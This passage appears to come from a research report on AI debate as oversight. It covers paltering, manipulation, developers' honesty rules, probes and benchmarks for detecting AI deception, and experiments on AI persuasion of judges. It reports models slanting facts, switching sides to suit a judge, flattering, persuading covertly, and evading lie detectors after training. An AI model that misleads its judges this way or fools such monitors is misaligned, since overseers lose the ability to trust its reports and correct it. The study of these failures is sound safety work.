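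### Is misleading as bad as lying?

The sellers and buyers in the paltering experiments disagreed about whether lying is worse than misleading someone with a true statement, a question philosophers have long debated. Jonathan Adler's *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997) defends the common view that lying is generally worse. Adler argues that a speaker who asserts something asks the listener to rely on his word. A listener who draws a false conclusion from a true statement bears some responsibility for it, because she made the inference herself.

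Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), replies that deceiving someone by misleading them is no better than lying to them, other things being equal. In one of her examples, George cooks a meal with peanut oil for Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully says that he didn't put any peanuts in. It would be absurd to think George any less guilty than if he had lied. Saul accepts that choosing to mislead instead of lying can reveal something about a person's character, but she doesn't think it makes the act better.

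Adler's argument is stronger when the listener could easily have asked another question and knew the speaker was an opponent, as the lawyer questioning Bronston did. It is weaker when the listener cannot check the facts and has good reason to rely on the speaker. Judges of AI systems are often in both positions, because they know a debater is arguing for one side but need its help to understand the subject.

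Some persuasion exploits a bias without deceiving anyone, so the dispute about lying does not settle whether that persuasion is wrong. Philosophers also ask whether it is *manipulation*, and they disagree about what manipulation is. One test case is a persuader that exploits a bias openly. Suppose the judge has to estimate how many patients in every 10,000 suffer serious side effects from the old drug. The persuader asks her whether the figure is above or below 900, then says it picked 900 only because a high number tends to pull people's estimates up. Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*, and Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that warning people about it did not eliminate it. The judge's estimate is likely to rise, although she has heard nothing false and knows what the persuader is doing.

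Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. The open persuader has hidden nothing, so by this definition it is not manipulating the judge. She cannot observe how the number affects her thinking, but if that made the influence hidden, the definition would cover nearly all influence, since people seldom observe how anything affects their thinking.

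On another common view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Anchoring probably qualifies, because seeing a number shifts the judge's estimate without giving her a reason to change it. But other biases work through reasoning. If a persuader cites four reports of one trial and the judge counts them as four trials, she has weighed the evidence but made a mistake. It would be odd to call only the persuader who used anchoring a manipulator, when both relied on the judge to make an error.

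Robert Noggle's account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), covers both cases. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards that should govern them, as the manipulator understands those standards. The open persuader tries to make the judge give weight to a number that it knows deserves none, so it is manipulating her whether or not it says so. This is the most useful of the three accounts for judging a debater's conduct. But it still depends on what the persuader intends, so it does not cover a sincere persuader who wins because the judge happens to favour newer medicines, a case that also matters to a developer who wants correct verdicts.

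### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also forbids influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and says it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The open persuader would pass that disclosure test but still break the rule against exploiting weaknesses.

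The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, take a similar position. They treat it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. They also tell models not to pursue their own agendas by steering users, for example through selective emphasis.

Neither set of rules clearly covers a debater assigned to defend an answer. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, and says that arguing a side or writing persuasively on request does not count as lying. OpenAI allows its models to present views from across a range of opinion when a user asks, and lets users override the default against lying. So a debater told to defend the wrong answer would probably not be lying under either document. It is less clear whether the debater may also exploit the judge's biases, because Anthropic's rule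 against exploiting psychological weaknesses may not be limited to sincere assertions. The judge also knows that the debater is arguing for an assigned side, but not which of its true statements are misleading, so she has only partly consented to being misled.

How models behave when given a side is easier to measure. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario had three facts in favour and three against. A model summarised the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once in the role of an employee whose institution wanted a particular outcome, such as more sign-ups. The second prompt contained no instruction to mislead anyone.

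Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries contained. The largest shift, from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was equivalent to dropping one extra unfavourable fact in about every eleven summaries. GPT-5.4 showed no shift. The models did change the order and wording of the facts. In the most affected configuration, DeepSeek v4 with extended reasoning, favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones in a further 17 per cent of the possible pairs. All 12 described the facts in terms more favourable to the institution. For instance, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" makes it sound small without changing the number.

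This is the closest evidence on how an AI system with an assigned side handles a fixed set of facts, and it is partly reassuring, because an opponent would rarely have to supply a missing fact. But the models had only six short facts to summarize, which made it easy to include them all. A debater with hundreds of documents and a word limit has to leave most of them out. Giannouris and colleagues also scored only the summaries, so their results don't show how far readers would have been misled. RLHF can also make models palter more, even without an assigned side.

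### Can machines detect misleading truths?

Researchers have built many tests for deception by AI systems, but few for misleading truths. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. The paper classifies deception by what it misrepresents, by how far it serves a goal of the system, and by three mechanisms: fabrication, omission and *pragmatic distortion*. Pragmatic distortion means technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. The categories can overlap, and the drug persuader uses both omission and pragmatic distortion.

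Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks. All of them tested fabrication and nine tested omission, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none made it the main focus. They suggest this gap exists because testers have to specify what the system should have said to test omission, and establish what a reader would infer to test pragmatic distortion. *JANUS*, published later in the year, partly fills the gap by comparing each model with its own neutral summary.

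Deception can be hard to detect from text alone, even when it doesn't rely on implicature. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected arguments in German and English from people who, much like assigned debaters, had to defend a given statement. They labelled an argument deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. Verbal signs that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns and less detail, had almost no relation to the labels. Trained classifiers and large language models that did well on older collections of deceptive texts performed near chance on this one.

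The language models mostly answered that the writers were being honest, and larger models showed the same bias. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the models' stated reasons and found that the models often treated factual accuracy as a sign of sincerity. This mistake would make a palter more convincing, because its statements are true.

A detector should do better if it can compare a statement with the information that the speaker left out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests this on news previews, the headline and image that people see before opening an article. A preview can be accurate and still give a different impression from the full story. Several openly available models often failed to recognise such previews even when given the full story, because they did not properly compare the two. After specialised training, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion.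 It could also rewrite headlines to make them less misleading, though this depended heavily on whether it had first identified the problem. In the drug case, a detector of this kind would need access to all ten trials, and a judge with that access would already be much harder to mislead.

The main alternative is to look inside the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and estimates some property, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. This internal activity may be harder for a model to disguise than its words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 examples, and their best ones beat AI monitors that read only an agent's actions at spotting sabotage in coding tasks. But they designed the probes to find statements that the model believes are false,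 and expressly excluded "misleading but true statements". A model that palters believes what it says, so even a perfect probe of this kind would not flag its statements.

A probe might still detect something other than falsehood in a misleading truth, and Berger tested whether it does. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He then trained probes on thousands of true and false statements and ran all three kinds of answer through three small language models. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as deceptive. For the first set of results, he trained the probes on isolated statements and tested them on the answers without the questions. For the second, every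 statement in training and testing was a reply to a question.

| Model | Setting | Lies flagged | Misleading non-falsehoods flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Isolated | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | Isolated | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Isolated | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
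| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Isolated probes missed about half of the misleading answers. Adding the question improved detection substantially and reduced false alarms, which makes sense because an implicature depends on what the speaker was asked. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But many of the misleading answers, like the one about predators, don't answer the question, so the probes may instead have detected a poor fit between question and answer. If so, they might miss a skilled persuader's true statements, which would fit the question much better.

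The probes also assessed answers that the models had not necessarily chosen. In a separate test, Berger told the models to deceive without lying and let them pick from the three options. After seeing two examples, Gemma picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67, but Mistral did so for only 22, fewer than expected by chance. So even some small models could tell a misleading truth from a lie when told to deceive without lying, though the test is only weak evidence of whether they would mislead this way unprompted.

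Results from AI agents using software tools are consistent with this. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probes caught 57 per cent of falsification cases, but 36 per cent of cases across all three kinds of deception. With the limit on wrongly flagged turns lowered to 1 per cent, they caught 19 per cent of falsification cases. The *Aletheia retrospective* from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, reports that omission and distorted reporting are hard even to label, because long tasks may contain no single false claim to compare with what the model believes.

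Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on four types of lie that differed from their training examples. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is chance. The probes averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. A probe trained on examples from each test set averaged 0.93, so the models' internal activity did contain usable information about these lies. A detector for misleading truths would probably also need examples of them, and it is difficult to decide which true statements mislead.

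Debate complicates lie detection further because a debater assigned a side is playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models speaking as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many failed to identify the falsehoods reliably. Many of the probes had learned to track things that merely accompanied truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following instructions, which a debater also does when it defends the wrong answer on request.

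Training may also weaken detection. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, compared models told to lie with models trained to lie, after verifying in the trained models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. On models told to lie, all four detectors tested worked better the more capable the model was. But detectors based on internal activity or on the probabilities a model assigns to its words got sharply worse on the models trained to lie. Misleading true statements are harder to detect than lies, and debate may also weaken detection because it trains debaters to win.

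Berger proposes looking for a different signal. Language models appear to represent what other people believe as well as what is true, so a probe might compare the two and flag statements that the model expects to leave its listener with a false belief. This would match the definition of paltering much better than a lie detector does. But it would work only if these representations guide what the model says, which researchers have not established. It would also miss a persuader that believes its own conclusion, or one that has learned which arguments win without representing the judge's beliefs.

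## Fitting the argument to the audience

*Tailoring* means fitting an argument to what the persuader knows or guesses about a particular audience. Suppose the drug persuader has room to describe only one favourable trial. One trial found fewer heart problems with the new drug, and another found fewer allergic reactions. The persuader would describe the first trial to a judge who is a cardiologist and worries about heart problems, and the second to a judge whose sister nearly died of an allergic reaction to a medicine, reporting each accurately.

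Tailoring matters most when audiences differ and space is short. Suppose each judge starts at even odds that the new drug is safer, then multiplies those odds by 3 if she sees the trial about her own worry and by 1.2 if she sees the other. The right trial brings her to 75 per cent and the wrong one to 55 per cent, so knowing the judge makes a difference of about 20 percentage points. If the persuader has room for both trials, either judge reaches odds of 3.6 to 1, or 78 per cent, and knowing which judge is which makes no difference.

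### The steps and what they require

The persuader first has to infer what the audience believes and how it tends to reason. It can draw on facts such as age and politics, things the person has said before, or the past verdicts of a regular judge. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models used earlier conversations with the participant, and others used a questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. People with personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information, so personalisation may also affect how much a system later learns about its user. Inferences can be wrong when a person does not fit the type. For example, a persuader may cite a heart trial to a cardiologist who worries more about allergies.

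Next, the persuader chooses the true points that will matter most to this audience. It needs facts that favour its side and some idea of how the audience will value each one. If no trial looked at allergic reactions, a liar could invent one, but a truthful persuader has nothing to offer the second judge.

Models can also slant the order and presentation of facts. Giannouris and colleagues found that models with an institutional goal put favourable facts earlier, and most also gave those facts more space. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most, shifting roughly 7 per cent of its text about the facts from unfavourable ones to favourable ones. But the models knew the reader's circumstances with or without the goal, so this shows that they slant their summaries but doesn't show that they fit the slant to the reader.

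Finally, the persuader adjusts to replies, which show what it guessed wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Conversations also leave room for more information, so adjusting to replies may explain only part of the gain. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) describes a model that wrote down its opponent's likely position and strategy before each turn of a debate. Eleven per cent of participants said this model had changed their minds, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary ChatGPT. But the study included only 38 debates between people and models, and the model that wrote down its opponent's position also followed special debating rules.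 A judge who only reads a finished transcript gives the persuader no replies, though the persuader can still respond to an opposing debater.

### Picking the side that suits the judge

A persuader that can choose which answer to defend can go further and argue for whatever the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge likely to disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice.

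The models often abandoned their earlier view for the side that suited the judge, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. This resembles *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, which training on human preferences can encourage. But the models were instructed to win, and switching was a reasonable way to do that.

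The experiment does not show that switching works. The real judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and did not play the character the debaters had read about. With this judge, the models won more often when they defended their own earlier view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared many of the debaters' views, in which case they would win more often with those views even if they argued no better for them. The judge probably had firm opinions of its own, since it picked the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, whichever model argued for it. A separate AI judge rated the arguments against the models' own views as clearer and more relevant.

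When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would predict in nearly every pairing. It could answer the first speaker's latest argument, and it had the last word.

### How persuasive AI systems are now

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in an average condition, moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained about 40 per cent of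 the effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive leading AI models and expert debaters were. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn a £1,000 prize.

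| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by a statistically insignificant 1 point and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could supply,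 and there is no sign that it understood its partners better.

In a final experiment, the AI also changed behaviour more than professional fundraisers did. People could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading does little to protect judge-based oversight, because the judge usually gives a verdict straight after reading the arguments.

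People in these experiments had agreed to discuss one topic with a partner who argued throughout. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

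The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it. Even among those who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert messages that named the policy were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

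Judges of AI debates are like the people who had the open conversation. They have to attend to the disputed question, and the persuader can devote every word to it. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade them may not protect them much. Participants recognised the open conversation as persuasion far more readily than the covert messages, yet it shifted their views about ten times as much. The covert result is more relevant to an AI assistant that tries to influence its supervisor while doing other work. Such an assistant would also risk exposure, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

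### How much personal data adds

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much personal data and several other factors contributed to persuasion. They put participants' initial ratings and written reasons in the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age and party, and used all of this to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would most persuade a given participant.

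| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Letting a reward model choose each reply, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |

The figures come from different sets of models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But no form of personalisation added more than one point. Some instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, and no other strategy did as well as using facts and evidence. Information density predicted persuasion much better. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the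 number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between conditions.

These results are evidence against the fear that an AI system could talk almost anyone into anything if it had their personal profile. They fit the arithmetic of the two judges, because a persuader that can make 37 claims doesn't much need to know in advance which one will work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why the number of claims predicts persuasion in their 2026 experiments. A debater with a strict word limit can't make as many claims, so personal data could help it more than these averages suggest.

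The comparison also leaves out the tailoring that happens during conversation, since models without personal data could still pick up each participant's objections and adjust to them. The 0.4 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already reveals a good deal about the person. The experiments did not test a system that had interacted with the same person for months. Velez and colleagues let participants bring over a summary of their preferences from their previous chatbot, but did not measure its effect.

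How far an argument moves someone seems to depend on who they are, though a simple profile may not capture the difference. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) estimated the gap in belief between hearing an AI argue for a conspiracy theory and hearing it argue against it. The gap was 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 among the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political identity, age and race made no reliable difference.

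For oversight, the reward model is the more worrying result in the table. It learned what tends to persuade people from earlier conversations, without any personal data, and this alone raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9. It added only about 0.6 points to models that large companies had already trained extensively. If a developer uses the same judge thousands of times, an AI system could learn that judge's habits in the same way.

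### When the persuader may use only true claims

Most of these persuaders could say false things, and many did. Costello and colleagues tested how much less persuasive a model is when it has to be accurate. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against it. An AI fact-checker judged 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so a model arguing for one was nearly always defending a false conclusion.

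| Version of GPT-4o | Claims rated false when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Telling the model to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue as instructed, it had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. Failures to argue for the theory therefore account for about two fifths of the lost effect, and less persuasive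 arguments account for the rest.

The 64 per cent is only a rough guide to what truthful persuasion can achieve. It may be too high, because some false claims remained and the model may have been more likely to defend theories with more true evidence behind them. It may also be too low, because the instruction may have made the model argue more cautiously as well as more truthfully. In the quarter of the standard model's pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, about the same as that model's overall average, which suggests that accuracy itself need not make the model much less persuasive.

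Costello and colleagues conclude that the truthful model was paltering. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context and place true statements side by side so that they implied something false. In a later experiment, they allowed four newer models to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. Among the three that usually complied, the models that lied more were not more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims, 41 per cent, and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 89 per cent, and raised it by 16.

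Experiments on political issues measured accuracy without restricting it. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Another model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, too, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that was false was also almost uncorrelated with whether its partner thought it had made things up.

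An accuracy rule weakened persuasion about conspiracy theories, while on political issues false claims seemed to add nothing. This is probably because policy questions usually have plenty of true considerations on both sides, so a persuader can make dozens of claims without inventing any, but most conspiracy theories have little good evidence behind them. Costello and colleagues' models made about as many checkable claims under the accuracy rule as before, but true claims were evidently less persuasive in support of a false theory. The drug question, with four favourable trials out of ten, is closer to the policy questions. If this explanation is right, a rule against false statements protects judges least where the evidence is truly mixed. None of these experiments varied personal data under such a rule, so we don't yet know how much more tailoring helps a persuader that cannot lie than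 one that can.

### Changing an attitude and changing a verdict

Most of these experiments measured movement along a scale, but a judge has to choose an answer, so the effect of a shift can depend on where the judge starts. A ten-point shift towards the wrong answer changes the verdict of a judge who was 45 per cent sure of it, but not of one who was 20 per cent sure. The people in the conspiracy experiments had chosen theories they were unsure about and started near the middle of the scale, where even the truthful model's 4.6 points could change a verdict. Political attitudes also rest partly on values, so changing one is not necessarily an error. A judge who switches from the right answer to the wrong one on a factual question has made a mistake, and an AI system may be rewarded for it.

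Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how people's answers changed after they talked with an AI system. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic, discussed five of them with the AI for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In one experiment with 420 students, the last discussion was about the correct answer each student was most confident in, at 95 per cent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong one. Of the students who talked with the AI, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a one-line message naming it.

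Experience helped only when participants learned the right answers. Some talked to an AI that had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier discussions. It changed 21 per cent of final verdicts among those who had received feedback after each discussion, compared with 48 per cent among those who had not. Initial confidence mattered too. In two earlier experiments, where the last question was the one participants had felt least sure about, the AI succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when participants started out confident. Even then, the advantage was modest for AI persuaders, which in another experiment won 78 per cent of the time with a true answer and 63 per cent with a false one.

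Flattery predicted success better than any other tactic examined, including when it came in the persuader's first message. This is a correlation, but if flattery does persuade, it would be an easy way to influence a judge, because the persuader needs to know little about her and doesn't have to say anything false about the question.

These results are weaker evidence about truthful persuasion than about persuasion in general. AI persuaders defending a wrong answer made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations. Across all 3,563 conversations, only 1.4 per cent contained misleading statements without any false ones. It is hard to reach the wrong answer to a physics or logic puzzle without a false step. A truthful persuader has much more room to mislead on a question that requires weighing many studies. The participants also heard from only one side, as a judge does in consultancy, so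 no opponent could point out the false steps.

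## What an opposing debater can and cannot correct

Suppose the drug persuader faces an opponent who argues for the old drug. The persuader shows the four trials that favour the new drug, and the opponent shows the other six. A judge with selection neglect then moves from 84 per cent for the new drug to the correct figure of about 31 per cent. She still ignores evidence that nobody shows her, but this no longer distorts her estimate because she has seen all ten trials.

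The persuader can respond by citing three separate reports of each of its four trials. If the judge also has correlation neglect, she counts twelve trials for the new drug and six for the old one. Her odds become 1.5¹²/1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and she gives the new drug a probability of 92 per cent. Two reports of each trial would have been enough to mislead her, since eight trials against six gives 69 per cent.

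If the opponent also reports each of its trials three times, the judge counts twelve against eighteen and gives the new drug about 8 per cent. That is too low, but she still picks the right drug. In general, if both sides report every trial *k* times, her odds for the new drug are (4/9)*ᵏ*, so repetition exaggerates what the full evidence shows but does not reverse it.

A bias therefore does the most harm when only one side exploits it. When both sides exploit it equally, the verdict can be right even though the judge is overconfident. That may be good enough for a training procedure that only rewards the winner, but not for a doctor who needs to know whether the risk is 8 or 31 per cent. The two sides may also be unable to exploit a bias equally. The new drug's manufacturer may have publicized its favourable trials widely, while the other six appeared only in obscure journals. And if the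 judge assumes that newer medicines are better, the opponent cannot use that assumption to help the old drug.

### What a reply can fix

Some of the persuader's tricks leave the opponent something specific to correct, so it doesn't have to copy them. It can supply missing trials and explain that the twelve reports describe only four trials. If the persuader implies that the trials generally favour the new drug by mentioning only those four, the opponent can correct that impression by saying that most trials found the opposite.

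An explanation helps only if the judge understands it and can adjust her belief by the right amount. If she goes back to counting four trials, she reaches 31 per cent. If she accepts the point but still treats the twelve reports as worth eight trials, she gives the new drug 69 per cent and picks the wrong one. *AI safety via debate* describes a similar risk. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and its opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one.

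Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose there, one exposed flaw should be enough to lose the debate. Otherwise debaters would have to answer every argument, and debates could not stay short. The rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, as in the drug case, because a flaw in one trial is little reason to doubt the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find arguments built on many pieces of weak evidence difficult to judge.

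Other advantages are harder to answer:

- **Speaking order.** Nobody can reply to the last speaker. Carro and colleagues' models won more often when they spoke second.
- **Length.** A persuader can make thirty true claims in the time it takes the opponent to put five of them in context.
- **Tone.** The opponent can point out that confident prose is not evidence, but this may work no better than warning people about anchoring. It may do better to write just as confidently.
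- **Prior beliefs.** Suppose the judge starts out 80 per cent sure that the new drug is safer because it is new. After seeing all ten trials she is still 64 per cent sure, and she picks the wrong drug.

In the last case, the opponent has to present the trials and also argue against the judge's starting belief. Irving and colleagues worry that this may not work, because people tend to assess an argument by whether it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call *belief bias*. They propose testing this by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring how the bias changes as debates get longer.

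### When competition brings out the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when competition between interested parties reveals more to a decision-maker who depends on them for verifiable information. If she is sophisticated and knows what information matters and what each party wants, she may not need competition, because her scepticism already leads even a single party to disclose the facts. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate her need for knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

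The drug debate meets that last condition. Every trial helps one drug and hurts the other, so one debater always wants to show it. Two companies selling similar new drugs would both want to hide a trial that cast doubt on that whole type of drug. A debate that only one side can win gives the debaters opposed interests, but the opponent must also know about the evidence, and two copies of the same AI model could both be unaware of the same trial. Even when opposed interests bring a trial to light, they don't stop the judge from counting it twice.

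*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can either increase or reduce the information persuaders reveal, compared with what they would reveal if they acted together for their joint benefit. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce this information, whatever the persuaders want, if and only if each persuader can add enough on its own to what the others reveal to reach any more informative outcome the group could produce.

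An example in Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides for *Competition in persuasion* violates this condition. Two companies each sell a drug that has a one in five chance of being good, and each company can test only its own. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be good. The table shows the average share of consumers that each company wins.

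| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals its drug's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, Company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals its drug's quality | Company 1: 20%, Company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies merged, they would reveal the quality of both drugs and sell more. The condition does hold when both persuaders choose facts from a common set, as the debaters do with the ten trials. A debate about computer code would come closer to meeting the condition if both debaters could read the whole program and run the same tests.

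Directly opposed persuaders can also protect the judge from the prosecutor whose investigation led her to convict 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. Suppose a defence lawyer can order tests too, and chooses one that proves the guilt of one of the 30 guilty defendants but reveals nothing about anyone else. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor would then do better by revealing more, and the defence could respond again.

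This stops only when the judge knows who is guilty. She then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones, whereas she got only 70 of the 100 verdicts right when the prosecutor acted alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in a working paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium in such zero-sum games if the persuaders' payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's beliefs. A verdict that flips when the probability of guilt reaches 50 per cent meets that requirement. The theorem assumes that persuaders can order any test at no cost, that the judge sees every result, and that she updates correctly. When the persuaders' interests are not fully opposed, they may fail to coordinate, which can leave the judge worse off than with less competition.

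Laboratory evidence gives this theory some support. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single persuader with two competing ones who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The competing persuaders revealed more in total.

### How long a truthful debate needs to be

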